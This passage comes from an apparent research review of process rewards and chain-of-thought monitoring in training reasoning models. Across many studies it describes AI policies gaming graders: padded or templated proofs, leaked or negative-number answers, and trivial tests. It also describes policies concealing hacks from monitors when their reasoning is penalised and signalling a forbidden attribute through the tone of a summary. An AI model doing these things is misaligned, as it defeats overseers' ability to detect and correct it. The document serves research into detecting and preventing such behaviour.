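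*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) examines the style of reasoning steps as a possible cause. If annotators tend to score steps higher when they have certain phrases or a certain length, a PRM trained on their labels will reward those features whether or not the reasoning is right. In one example, the PRM gives a score of 0.973 to a step that requires x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible.

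They treat style as a confounder, a factor that affects both the trace and its label, and remove its influence with a standard formula from causal inference:

adjusted score = Σ_z (score of the step if its style were z) × P(z)

Here P(z) is the share of steps written in style z. Suppose a step would score 0.9 with a favoured phrase and 0.3 without it, and half of all steps contain the phrase. The adjusted score is 0.6 with or without the phrase, so the policy gains nothing by adding it.

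Applying the formula requires a way to change only the style. Song and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits the PRM's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They select the features whose activity on wrong steps with high scores differs most from their activity on all other steps. They then set these features to a range of typical values and average the resulting scores.

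When the corrected PRM guided a search for solutions, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.2% on MATH and from 77.9% to 79.5% on GSM8K. But the correction lowered the scores of overrated steps by only about 0.04 on average, so a step like the one scored 0.973 would usually keep a very high score. The features may also reflect something other than style, because the comparison would pick up anything that distinguishes overrated steps from the rest. Most importantly, the policy in these experiments stayed fixed, whereas a policy in training could learn to exploit features that the correction doesn't cover.

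### A grader that rewarded the look of a proof

Exploitation is hardest to notice when there is no final answer to check. The Chinese company MiniMax trained its M2 model to write olympiad proofs, with a single language model scoring each proof against a rubric for that problem. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, describe it, the training metrics looked healthy for several hundred iterations. Meanwhile, the policy had learned to do four things:

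- write longer proofs, which grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters;
- follow a template with numbered steps and a "Verification" section, even where it made no mathematical sense;
- write "it can be shown" or "after simplification" where the hard part of the argument belonged;
- use phrasings that this particular judge preferred.

A blog post about the same work, MiniMax's *MaxProof*, reports that the share of proofs opening with "We are given" rose from 10% to 90%. The share of proofs that scored at least 0.7 in training but no more than 0.3 from an independent grader rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. The problem was much worse among proofs with perfect scores. A separate judge model regraded 30 of these from late in the run and found 17% correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect. It gave them an average score of 0.55, compared with 0.99 from the training grader.

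One of the perfect-scoring proofs is for a problem from the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad. Six boxes in a row hold one coin each. One kind of move takes a coin from a box and adds two to the next box. The other takes a coin from a box and swaps the contents of the next two. Can some sequence of moves leave the first five boxes empty and exactly 2010^(2010^2010) coins in the last? The policy defined a weight for each arrangement, asserted that the moves could adjust this weight to any integer, found no obstacle and answered yes.

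The second judge gave this proof 0.05 and correctly wrote that its central claim had no support. But the judge also wrote that the correct answer is no, because both moves preserve a certain sum modulo 2011. The correct answer is yes, and the moves don't both preserve that sum. It counts a coin in the first box as 1, in the second as 2, in the third as 4 and so on, so a single move of the first kind can change it from 63 to 66. The proof therefore reaches the right answer through unsound reasoning, and a check on the final answer would have accepted it. The example also shows that the judge behind the 17% figure makes serious mistakes.

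### Taking the lowest of three scores

For its next model, M3, MiniMax rebuilt the grader. Simple rules give zero to proofs that are empty, repetitive or too long. A language model then strips out stock openings, step headings and verification sections, leaving little besides the mathematics for three judges to score. Two use the rubric, and the third looks directly for errors without one. The reward is the lowest of the three scores.

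MiniMax chose the lowest score because wrongly accepting a proof does more harm in training than wrongly rejecting one. When the grader accepts a flawed proof, the policy learns to write more like it, whereas a wrong rejection usually loses just one candidate among many.

Suppose each judge accepts 90% of sound proofs and 10% of unsound ones, and their mistakes are independent. All three then accept 73% of sound proofs and 0.1% of unsound ones, which raises the ratio of the two rates from 9 to 729. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the second and third add nothing. Real judges share some of their mistakes, and a policy that trains against all three will tend to find those.

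*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) suggests how much the choice of judges matters. Its system accepts a proof only if two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron model approve it eight times each. One version alone wrongly accepted 4.5% of incorrect proofs. Adding the second version cut this to 1.1%, while adding a third version instead cut it only to 3.4%. Requiring only 14 of the 16 approvals raised the rate from about 1% to 17%. *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* similarly rejects a proof as soon as any check finds a convincing mistake. The Nemotron figures come from selecting among finished proofs, which puts less optimization pressure on the graders than training would.

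M3 itself earned full marks on 9 of 12 problems from two recent olympiads, and experts confirmed that all nine proofs were complete and correct. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what effect taking the lowest score had, because M3 is a newer model than M2 and chose each proof after a long search that filtered out weaker candidates. The experts also found that several proofs relied on exhaustive case analysis and missed the essential structure of the problem. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the strict reward, which favours the most defensible argument.

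### Which other defences have been tested

Advocates of process rewards can reply that many of these graders were weak, had little information about the problem and stayed the same throughout training. They recommend rubrics for each problem, reference solutions, a check on the outcome, and graders that developers update as the policy changes.

Tests of rubrics in reinforcement learning have had mixed results. Yuan and colleagues' rubric-trained policy showed no sign of learning to get unsound solutions past Gemini. M2's grader also had a rubric for each problem, but the policy learned to match the rubric's keywords. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed that its responses satisfied the rubric even when the required derivation was missing, and the judge sometimes gave these responses high scores.

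A better judge doesn't always help, because the flaw can be in the rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the reward added up points for each criterion a response met. Training made responses cover more of the criteria, but they were less appropriate than the untrained model's responses when judged by separate criteria from physicians. Switching to a judge from another model family didn't change the ranking. Regrouping the criteria made the responses more appropriate without reducing coverage.

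*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out some criteria at random in each training step, so that the policy can't tailor its responses to a fixed list. To detect exploitation, it regrades responses every 20 steps with a stronger judge from another model family and counts the criteria that only the training judge marks as met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a panel of three frontier models, and counts a criterion as met only when all three agree. The panel and the training judge use the same rubric, so any gap between their verdicts comes from how they apply it.

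The evidence on reference solutions comes mostly from fixed collections of proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a grader with neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme overrated weak proofs by an average of 1.7 points on a seven-point scale. Even its best grader sometimes overrated proofs that followed the marking scheme's structure but had false central claims. In *QED-Nano* (2026), adding a reference solution to a marking scheme made grading slightly worse.

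Showing a labelling model the final answer can even bring back the bias that process rewards are meant to remove. When Rahman and colleagues gave the correct answer to the model that labelled their training data, it tended to accept flawed steps in solutions with right answers and reject sound steps in solutions with wrong ones. PRMs trained on these labels were worse at finding errors than those trained on the majority votes.

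Outcome checks have the best support from training experiments. In PURE, for example, occasional outcome rewards prevented the later collapse. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based methods, describes a system for writing graphics-processor code in which superficially meeting the rubric earns no reward unless the code works. Such a check removes the reward for empty responses and appended problems, but it doesn't help with false positives like the coin proof.

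Updating the grader is the least tested of these defences. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) develops a proof grader alongside the agents it grades, by rewriting the grader's instructions. The first revision instructed the grader to ignore unsupported claims and arguments that only resemble the reference. A later revision brought its grades closer to those of humans, and it credited valid proofs that took a different approach from the reference. The human grades supplied information that the agents' proofs could not. PRIME's updates to its scoring model lack such information because they use only outcome labels.

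## When the written reasoning does not produce the answer

A process reward can act only on what the policy writes. If the policy gets its answer some other way and then writes a derivation to fit it, a better grader improves only the derivation. So even with a perfect grader, the argument for process rewards needs its fourth premise, that the trace produces the answer.

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports that traces are not always faithful. To test whether a trace is faithful, an experimenter can change it and see whether the answer changes too, since reading it isn't enough to tell.

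### Two measures of what a trace contributes

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned this idea into two measures. For causal importance of reasoning (CIR), they cut the trace off after k tokens and make the model answer at once. Let pₖ be the probability that the model then gives its original final answer, and p_T the probability after the full trace of T tokens. The score is

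CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

It is zero when the two are equal, so CIR is zero if the model's confidence in its answer is the same at the start and end of the trace. Suppose two policies write the same correct solution to the baker problem, word for word, but one works out the answer as it writes and the other has memorised it. The table compares their traces, cut at four points, using base-2 logarithms.

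| Share of trace kept | Works it out: pₖ | Divergence | Memorised: pₖ | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Average (CIR) | | 0.33 | | 0.01 |

A grader would have to give the two traces the same score, because the text is identical.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the trace, then ask a verifier model, GPT-4o-mini, for an answer twice, once with the question and the trace and once with only the trace:

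SR = 1 if the two answers agree, and 0 otherwise.

A trace that reaches "30 ÷ 5" passes, but one that only states a plan to count the rolls, subtract the burnt ones and divide by the bag size probably fails, because the numbers appear only in the question.

Both measures test whether the written reasoning affects the answer, but neither tests whether it is sound, so a grader still has to judge that. The baker's faulty trace, with 3 × 12 = 34, would probably pass the second test because it also reaches "30 ÷ 5". If a policy writes that the longest option is usually right and chooses accordingly, its trace may well have high causal importance.

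### What outcome rewards do to both

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with an outcome reward on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of generated puzzles whose answers a program can score. Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1, so the model's answer was mostly fixed before it wrote anything.

Both measures rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, for example, the policy learned to write out slopes and line equations and to calculate where the lines met. On a task of rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to vague plans. Tasks that began with low scores rarely recovered.

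To check that the traces were not contributing to the answers, Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, without a trace. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the direct-answer models did about 5 points better on average. Where at least one measure was high, the models that wrote out their reasoning did 18 points better.

Written reasoning that doesn't affect the answer isn't always a sign of cheating. A model that can rotate a small grid without writing anything down has done what the developer asked. But a process reward on such a task would grade text that makes no difference to the answer, and the model could learn to write better text without changing anything else. The risk may be smaller in mathematics, since the tasks where Yu and colleagues mention the reasoning gaining causal importance are mathematical. All of this evidence comes from a small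 model, though, and *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites other work in which RLVR lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady.

Larger models could make the problem worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining can also solve more without writing out their reasoning. A grader of the text therefore has less of their reasoning to evaluate.

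### Rewarding reliance on the trace

If outcome rewards don't make the policy depend on its trace, a developer can reward that dependence directly. Yu and colleagues added one of the two measures to the outcome reward:

R = R_outcome + SR, or R = R_outcome + CIR.

To save computation, they cut the trace at every tenth of its length instead of at every token. Training on either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with outcome rewards alone. The training used no expert-written reasoning for the policy to copy. But the extra reward carries no information about how to do the task, and it didn't reliably help where the untrained model was almost always wrong.

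A policy could easily earn the SR reward by copying the question into its trace. Yu and colleagues therefore regraded the traces with a stricter version that also deletes paraphrases of the question. The scores still rose, which removes most of this concern. Yu and colleagues report no similar check for CIR. A policy could raise that score by starting its trace with misleading reasoning, so that a shortened trace points to the wrong answer.

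Showing the model a few good examples also raised both measures. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both had been close to zero and fine-tuned the model on explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini before the reinforcement learning. With 64 explanations, CIR ended at around 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR at around 0.65 instead of below 0.1. With enough examples, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. The traces may have been idle partly because the model didn't know how to write useful ones.

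*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* proposes dropping a random step during training, then rewarding the policy if its answer changes and penalising it if not. This would discourage careful work. If a model solves the baker problem and then checks that 6 × 5 = 30, dropping the check would not change the answer, so the model would be penalised. *CRoS* (2026) scrambles the trace instead, and reports gains in both accuracy and faithfulness.

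None of these results measures how often models take shortcuts. When a policy's answer depends on its trace, a grader can judge reasoning that actually affects the answer, but Yu and colleagues didn't combine their rewards with a judgement of whether each step was valid.

### Using truncation to find hidden shortcuts

Low causal importance shows that the policy didn't need its trace to reach the answer, but not what it used instead. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where the policy had used a loophole. Their method, TRACE, is based on the assumption that exploiting a loophole takes less work than solving the problem, so a policy that exploits one should be able to get its reward after only a small part of its trace.

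TRACE cuts the reasoning trace at several points, forces an answer at each point and records the average reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of the trace kept. Suppose the cuts are at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A policy that solves the problem might get rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an area of 0.275. A policy that finds the answer in the prompt might get 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.9. TRACE flags a response as a hack if its score is above the policy's average score before reinforcement learning.

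Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted loopholes in mathematics and coding problems. In one mathematics set, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem ID. When asked how many ways there are to arrange seven books under certain conditions, the policy wrote 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48. The product is 96, but 48 was the answer in the prompt. In another set, the checking program accepted any negative number. The policy's reasoning produced 115,200, but its final answer was −115,200.

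The second loophole shows why TRACE tracks the reward and not a particular answer. A policy might give a different negative number each time its reasoning is cut short, which would make the reasoning look causally important even though every one of those answers would earn full reward.

To find out which responses were hacks, the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the policy still succeeded. They then compared TRACE with a large language model that read the traces. The table shows F1 scores for a 3-billion-parameter policy trained with leaked answers.

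| Problems | TRACE | Model reading the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | close to 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Coding | about 0.6 | below 0.1 |

In mathematics, the reading model had mostly relied on logical errors, such as the false product in the book problem. A process reward would penalise those errors. The policy might respond by solving the problem, which would be an improvement, but it might instead write a cleaner justification for the leaked answer, and the reading model would then lose its best clue. In coding, the policy already explained the leaked solution so smoothly that its hacked traces looked like honest ones.

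TRACE has limitations. It would mistake a policy that can see the answer at once for one that is hacking, which is one reason to use hard problems, as Wang, Joshi and colleagues did. Its threshold is also valid only if the initial policy was honest. And when a 1.5-billion-parameter coding policy learned to skip its trace altogether, TRACE had no reasoning to truncate. However, the method does work without prior knowledge of the loophole, and the researchers identified the loopholes they had planted by grouping responses by their scores.

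### What happens when the text itself is penalised

An accident at Google shows the effect of penalizing written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures. During training, the policy's use of terms related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

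In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking in the policy's reasoning stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. If the solution features give a reasonable estimate of the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks about quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. The reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end, so the penalty had made it less informative but still useful.

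OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model for thoughts of cheating reduced cheating somewhat, but almost none of the remaining cheating was visible in its reasoning.

### Penalising a mention and rewarding a derivation

Penalizing a model for mentioning a shortcut is different from rewarding it for a valid derivation, though critics often cite these results on the penalty as evidence against process rewards in general. A model can avoid the penalty by leaving out a sentence and still take the shortcut. To earn the reward, it has to write steps that lead to the answer. On a problem within its ability, the easiest way to write those steps may be to actually follow them.

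A valid derivation also has value however the policy first reached the answer. Mathematicians often guess a result and prove it later, and the proof is no less useful for that. But when the policy's shortcut gives a wrong answer, no valid argument for that answer exists. A policy that still relies on the shortcut will write an invalid argument, and its training will have taught it to make such arguments look good.

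The evidence on penalties therefore applies only partly to rewarding reasoning. It shows that changing the written reasoning need not change the policy's behaviour, but not that a policy can fake a derivation as easily as it can leave out a remark. OpenAI also notes that its policy could hide its hacks only because the monitor, the model that checked for cheating, read the reasoning and not the actions. A grader that read the whole response would have seen the policy disable the tests.

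Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) come closer to rewarding derivations in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hard mathematics problems, again with a checking program that accepted any negative number. They instructed a second copy of the model, the monitor, to judge whether the reasoning was logical and genuinely solved the problem, and the model being trained earned extra reward for passing. It learned to write convincing solutions with correct intermediate steps and then give a negative number anyway. It hacked the checking program 96.9% of the time, compared with 99.1% without the monitor.

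So a reward for reasoning that looks valid can fail as badly as a penalty on confessions. But this monitor was small and was not given the final answer. If it had been given both, or if a program had compared the result in the trace with the one in the answer, a derivation of 12 followed by an answer of −12 would have received no reward. The experiment is strong evidence against grading the reasoning separately from the answer, but weaker evidence against a gated reward whose grader reads both. Even that grader can't detect a cue that the policy uses but never writes down.

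### A reward for traces that predict the answer

Anwar and colleagues' remedy was to tie the trace and the output together with a third reward, based on mutual information. This quantity measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another, in this case how much the trace tells you about the output once you know the question. GRPO already samples a group of K traces for each problem, so the estimate for response i can use the rest of the group for comparison:

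Îᵢ = log π(oᵢ | zᵢ, x) − log [(1/K) Σₖ π(oᵢ | zₖ, x)].

Here x is the problem, zᵢ the trace, oᵢ the output, and π(o | z, x) the probability that the policy gives output o after trace z. The first term is high if the output is likely after its own trace, and the second is high if it is likely after any of the traces.

In a group of four, if an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275 and the estimate is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the policy answers −1 with a probability of 0.9 after every trace, the estimate is zero. Anwar and colleagues used groups of 16, divided the estimate by the length of the output, and scaled and capped the result before adding it to the other rewards.

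They tested the method on three kinds of task, each with a way to cheat:

- the mathematics problems, where any negative number passed;
- short Python problems, where the policy could write code to fit two visible tests, while a third test stayed hidden;
- translating mathematical statements into Lean, where the reward required only that the statement compile, so a trivial one would do.

The table shows the share of final responses that passed the flawed check but failed the true one. The "oracle" setup rewards the policy when the monitor judges it correctly, which requires knowing the correct verdict. The last row comes from training directly on the true check.

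| Reward | Mathematics | Python | Lean | Lean, Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 99.1% | 95.7% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| Task and monitor | 96.9% | 72.0% | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Task, monitor and mutual information | 1.3% | 11.9% | 25.8% | 18.4% |
| Task, monitor and oracle | 0.7% | 5.5% | 6.3% | not tested |
| True reward | 2.6% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 3.7% |

The first column changes most. Under the first two rewards, the policy solved at most 1.4% of the mathematics problems. With mutual information added, it solved 19.0%, not far below the 23.6% it solved when trained on the true reward. On the Python problems, 71.2% of its programs were fully correct with mutual information added, compared with 78.3% when trained on the true reward.

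With the monitor alone, the policy can learn to write reasoning that doesn't reflect what it does. The mutual-information reward ties the reasoning to the output, but alone it wouldn't discourage cheating, because a trace that openly describes a planned hack predicts the hack very well. With both, the trace has to predict the output without revealing a hack, and the simplest way to manage that is not to hack. The table doesn't separate the effects of the two, so it only supports crediting the combination.

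Anwar and colleagues also report that the monitor's accuracy in mathematics recovered from 6.4% to 94.3%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because when the policy hacks 1.3% of the time, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 98.7% of the time. In Lean, the monitor was right only 51.2% of the time after training with mutual information, while one that never raised an alarm would have been right about 74% of the time. The fall in hacking is better evidence because it was measured without the monitor.

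### Private codes and copied answers

The estimate depends on how the policy itself interprets its trace, so it can't distinguish clear reasoning from a code that only the policy can interpret. Anwar and colleagues tried to provoke such a code by rewarding a 3-billion-parameter policy for solving equations such as 32u + 4 = 3044 while leading the monitor to predict that the policy would fail. Without the mutual-information reward, the policy did some steps without writing them in its trace, which cut its accuracy from nearly 100% to about 60%.

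Five runs with the mutual-information reward had three different outcomes. In one, the policy stopped misleading the monitor and wrote everything out. In three, it partly succeeded at both aims, sometimes by writing mistakes that it then ignored. In the last, it wrote traces that the monitor couldn't follow. These had the highest mutual information, but the policy could no longer solve the equations. A 3-billion-parameter model evidently can't reason well in a private code, but the experiment doesn't show whether a much stronger model could.

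A simpler trick is to copy the output into the trace. In Lean, 53% of traces from the policy trained with mutual information contained the complete final statement, compared with none from the policy trained on the true reward. Much of this was drafting, since the policy often wrote a candidate statement and sometimes corrected it. Deleting the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 points in any of the three settings.

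Anwar and colleagues then told a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, how the reward worked and how to exploit it. A judge found deliberate exploitation in only 1.1% of its responses, although the share of traces that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 3.8% to 26%. Under the ordinary prompt, the model answered 81.6% of science questions correctly with the mutual-information reward and 91.4% with a plain task reward. The gap disappeared under the prompt that explained the exploit, so it is unclear how much the method reduces accuracy.

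### Whether to leave the reasoning unscored

OpenAI and Google both try to avoid rewarding or penalising the reasoning of their main models, mainly because they use the traces to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI found that a monitor caught far more hacks when it read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Penalising a model for what it writes can train it to write something else. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give Google's accidental run as an example of why the company doesn't penalise the contents of the reasoning.

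Developers who avoid putting pressure on the reasoning give up possible gains, a sacrifice that OpenAI's paper *CoT Monitoring* calls a "monitorability tax". The company accepts that light pressure can make a model both more capable and better behaved, but objects that a developer would find it hard to tell when the model had begun to hide things, because the reasoning would no longer reveal them.

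Small amounts of training pressure on written reasoning don't always do visible damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models during training, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had much effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have raised. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is more critical of Anthropic, but adds that the company's claims about risk don't rely much on readable reasoning. Avoiding such training matters more to a developer the more its safety case depends on reading its models' reasoning.

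Researchers who reward the reasoning can fairly reply that unscored reasoning doesn't stay faithful by itself. Yu and colleagues saw the causal importance of reasoning fall on nearly half their tasks under outcome rewards alone. In Anwar and colleagues' mathematics and Lean tasks, the policy began to write innocent-looking traces before its hacked outputs, even though the reward included no monitor. In their Python tasks, it mostly hacked openly. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways reasoning can come to look safe when a monitor sees only the output. A model that learns to produce safe-looking outputs may generalise and write safe-looking reasoning too. The output also depends on the text before it, so safe-looking reasoning can make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both.

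These researchers conclude that developers should train models to produce informative traces rather than hope that they will. Their results are encouraging, but most come from models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and Anwar and colleagues chose their loopholes themselves. A frontier model has more ways to satisfy a reward without doing what the developer intended, and it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

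The two camps also use traces for different purposes. A developer who wants to teach a policy to derive its answers has to reward good derivations, while one who wants to detect cheating needs traces in which the policy can admit it without penalty. The case against penalising admissions is strong, and the case against rewarding valid derivations is weaker, at least where the grader also reads the answer. However, a policy that learns to write presentable mathematics may become less candid elsewhere, which these experiments don't test.

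Truncation tests are useful to both sides of the debate as long as their results are not part of the reward. A developer who trains with a process reward can cut a sample of traces short every few hundred training steps and measure causal importance, or how much the final answer depends on the written reasoning. A fall would suggest that the model is writing derivations it doesn't use. If causal importance is part of the reward, a high score may mean only that the model has learned to write traces that lead to a different answer when cut short.

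## Rewarding each step by approval, without the outcome

Researchers use "process supervision" to mean two different things. In the first, which covers most of the process rewards described so far, a weighted sum or a gate combines a score for the reasoning with a reward that still depends on the result. An early step then earns credit whenever it helps produce a rewarded result, even if no one understands how. In the second, an overseer, which can be a person or a model, judges each step as the policy takes it, and nothing that happens later changes that step's reward.

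David Lindner of Google DeepMind, who helped develop a method of this kind, said in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025) that some people originally used "process supervision" to mean exactly this. In work on reasoning models, the term now usually means rewarding individual steps while still training the policy to maximise the sum of those rewards.

### The case against rewarding results

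Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, set out the argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, and credit Paul Christiano and Jonathan Uesato with most of its new ideas. They point out that people often trust a result because they understand how it was produced. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because its deployment followed a well-understood plan, not because they had seen similar telescopes succeed.

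Their safety argument starts from the fact that nobody can specify a goal such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers reward a proxy. A capable enough system may find it easier to raise that proxy by tampering with a sensor or corrupting an institution than by doing the job. If training never uses the measured result, the system gains no reward by manipulating it. An AI business adviser, for example, would be rewarded for decisions that a well-informed supervisor considers good beforehand, not for the profits that follow. This also makes training possible when results arrive too late to use, as with a forecast for thirty years ahead.

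Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that training on results is hard to resist, because it can almost always improve a system on any single metric. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end replaced the structured systems that came first.

Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, objects that each visible step is the outcome of hidden thinking. If an AI thinks for five hours and then proposes an email, the supervisor sees only the email. Byrnes came to accept a narrower version of the idea, which he attributes to Holden Karnofsky. In this version, the AI thinks without access to the outside world, people audit a sample of its proposed actions before anyone carries them out, and training uses only those audits. Training then can't reinforce an action for its effects on the world, even if nobody can follow the thinking behind it.

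### How MONA divides the credit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this into a training method. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), the policy learns to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + r_T

where T is the last step. Under MONA, it learns to maximise only

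rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ.

The first term is the immediate reward for that step. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training optimises each step only for that step's combined reward, so any foresight has to come from the overseer. The developer implements this by splitting each recorded attempt into single steps, treating each step as a complete attempt with its own reward, and running the usual training algorithm.

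MONA can therefore still use some results. If the last step is to write a program, MONA can reward that step if the program passes tests, but none of that reward goes to earlier steps.

MONA's effect on a reasoning model depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues end a step wherever the policy receives a reward or a response from its environment. When RLVR gives one reward for a whole response, the trace and the answer form a single step, and MONA would change nothing. To use MONA against shortcuts inside a trace, a developer would have to divide the trace into parts and have an overseer approve each one. The published experiments use tasks with separate actions, and Lindner mentions training on reasoning traces as a subject for follow-up work.

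### Three environments, each with a hack

In the first environment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash writes ten tests for a programming problem, and a language model scores whether they are valid and correct. Gemini then writes a program and earns reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passes. The hack is to write tests that are correct but trivial. After about 500 training steps of ordinary RL, the policy answered a sorting problem with ten copies of one test, which used an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA policy wrote a program that sorted the list. Ordinary RL earned more measured reward, but MONA did better on hidden tests. The set-up is artificial, since the researchers had to create room for improvement by telling Gemini that it was a bad programmer.

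In the second, Gemini summarises a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan after reading only that summary. In the made-up data, accepting Welsh applicants and rejecting English ones is always correct, whereas checking whether income exceeds expenses is correct only 70% of the time. A monitor penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. With ordinary RL, Gemini learned to signal the nationality through the summary's tone. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary reported a very low debt-to-income ratio, but for an otherwise identical English applicant it warned of very little disposable income.

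Farquhar and colleagues confirmed the hack by changing only the nationality on each application. The ordinary RL policy's reward fell sharply, while the MONA policy's hardly changed. The monitor almost never flagged either policy. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and ordinary RL still produced hidden signals. They think Gemini already tended not to mention nationality, so the penalty probably didn't cause the concealment.

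The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. Each box in the hole earns a reward of 1, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The hack is to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. To set the approval, the researchers trained a separate policy that pushes in only one box, and scored each action by the reward this policy could expect to earn afterwards. Blocking the camera doesn't help that policy push in its one box, so the action gains no approval.

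In a neural-network version of this experiment, ordinary RL led to hacking in 91.5% of episodes and intended behavior in 7.7%, while MONA led to no hacking and intended behavior in 99.9%. Heath (2026) calculated these rates in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* from the original team's published data, so the calculation is a check on the analysis but not a replication of the training. Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA from a policy that always hacked, and the policy unlearned the hack. MONA therefore changes what training reinforces, rather than only keeping the policy from discovering the hack.

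### Why the slanted summary stops paying

In the loan environment, a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. Deciding from income and expenses alone is right 70% of the time, so it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Suppose a slanted summary lets the policy recover the nationality every time, raising its average reward to 1. The monitor rates each summary from 0 to 10 for references to nationality, and each point subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The table shows the total reward used to train the summary step.

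| Summary | Monitor's rating | Ordinary RL | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Slanted | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Slanted | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Slanted | 7 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

Ordinary RL favours the slanted summary until the monitor's rating reaches 7, a score the monitor is told to give only to summaries that discuss nationality explicitly. With MONA, a rating of 1 is enough to discourage it. A process reward added to an outcome reward has to outweigh everything the hack will earn later, whereas under MONA the overseer only has to slightly prefer the honest step, which it can do without recognising the hack if the hack's first step looks a little odd.

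When the monitor notices nothing, both summaries score 0 under MONA, so training neither encourages nor discourages slanted summaries. Filan asks Lindner about the same problem in the programming environment, where trivial tests are just as correct as thorough ones. Lindner replies that the language model scoring the tests probably also favoured thorough ones, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team never tried a score based on correctness alone. Ordinary RL used the same scorer and still learned the hack, so MONA did help prevent it, but its success may have depended on the scorer's unintended preference.

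### Hacks that fit inside one step

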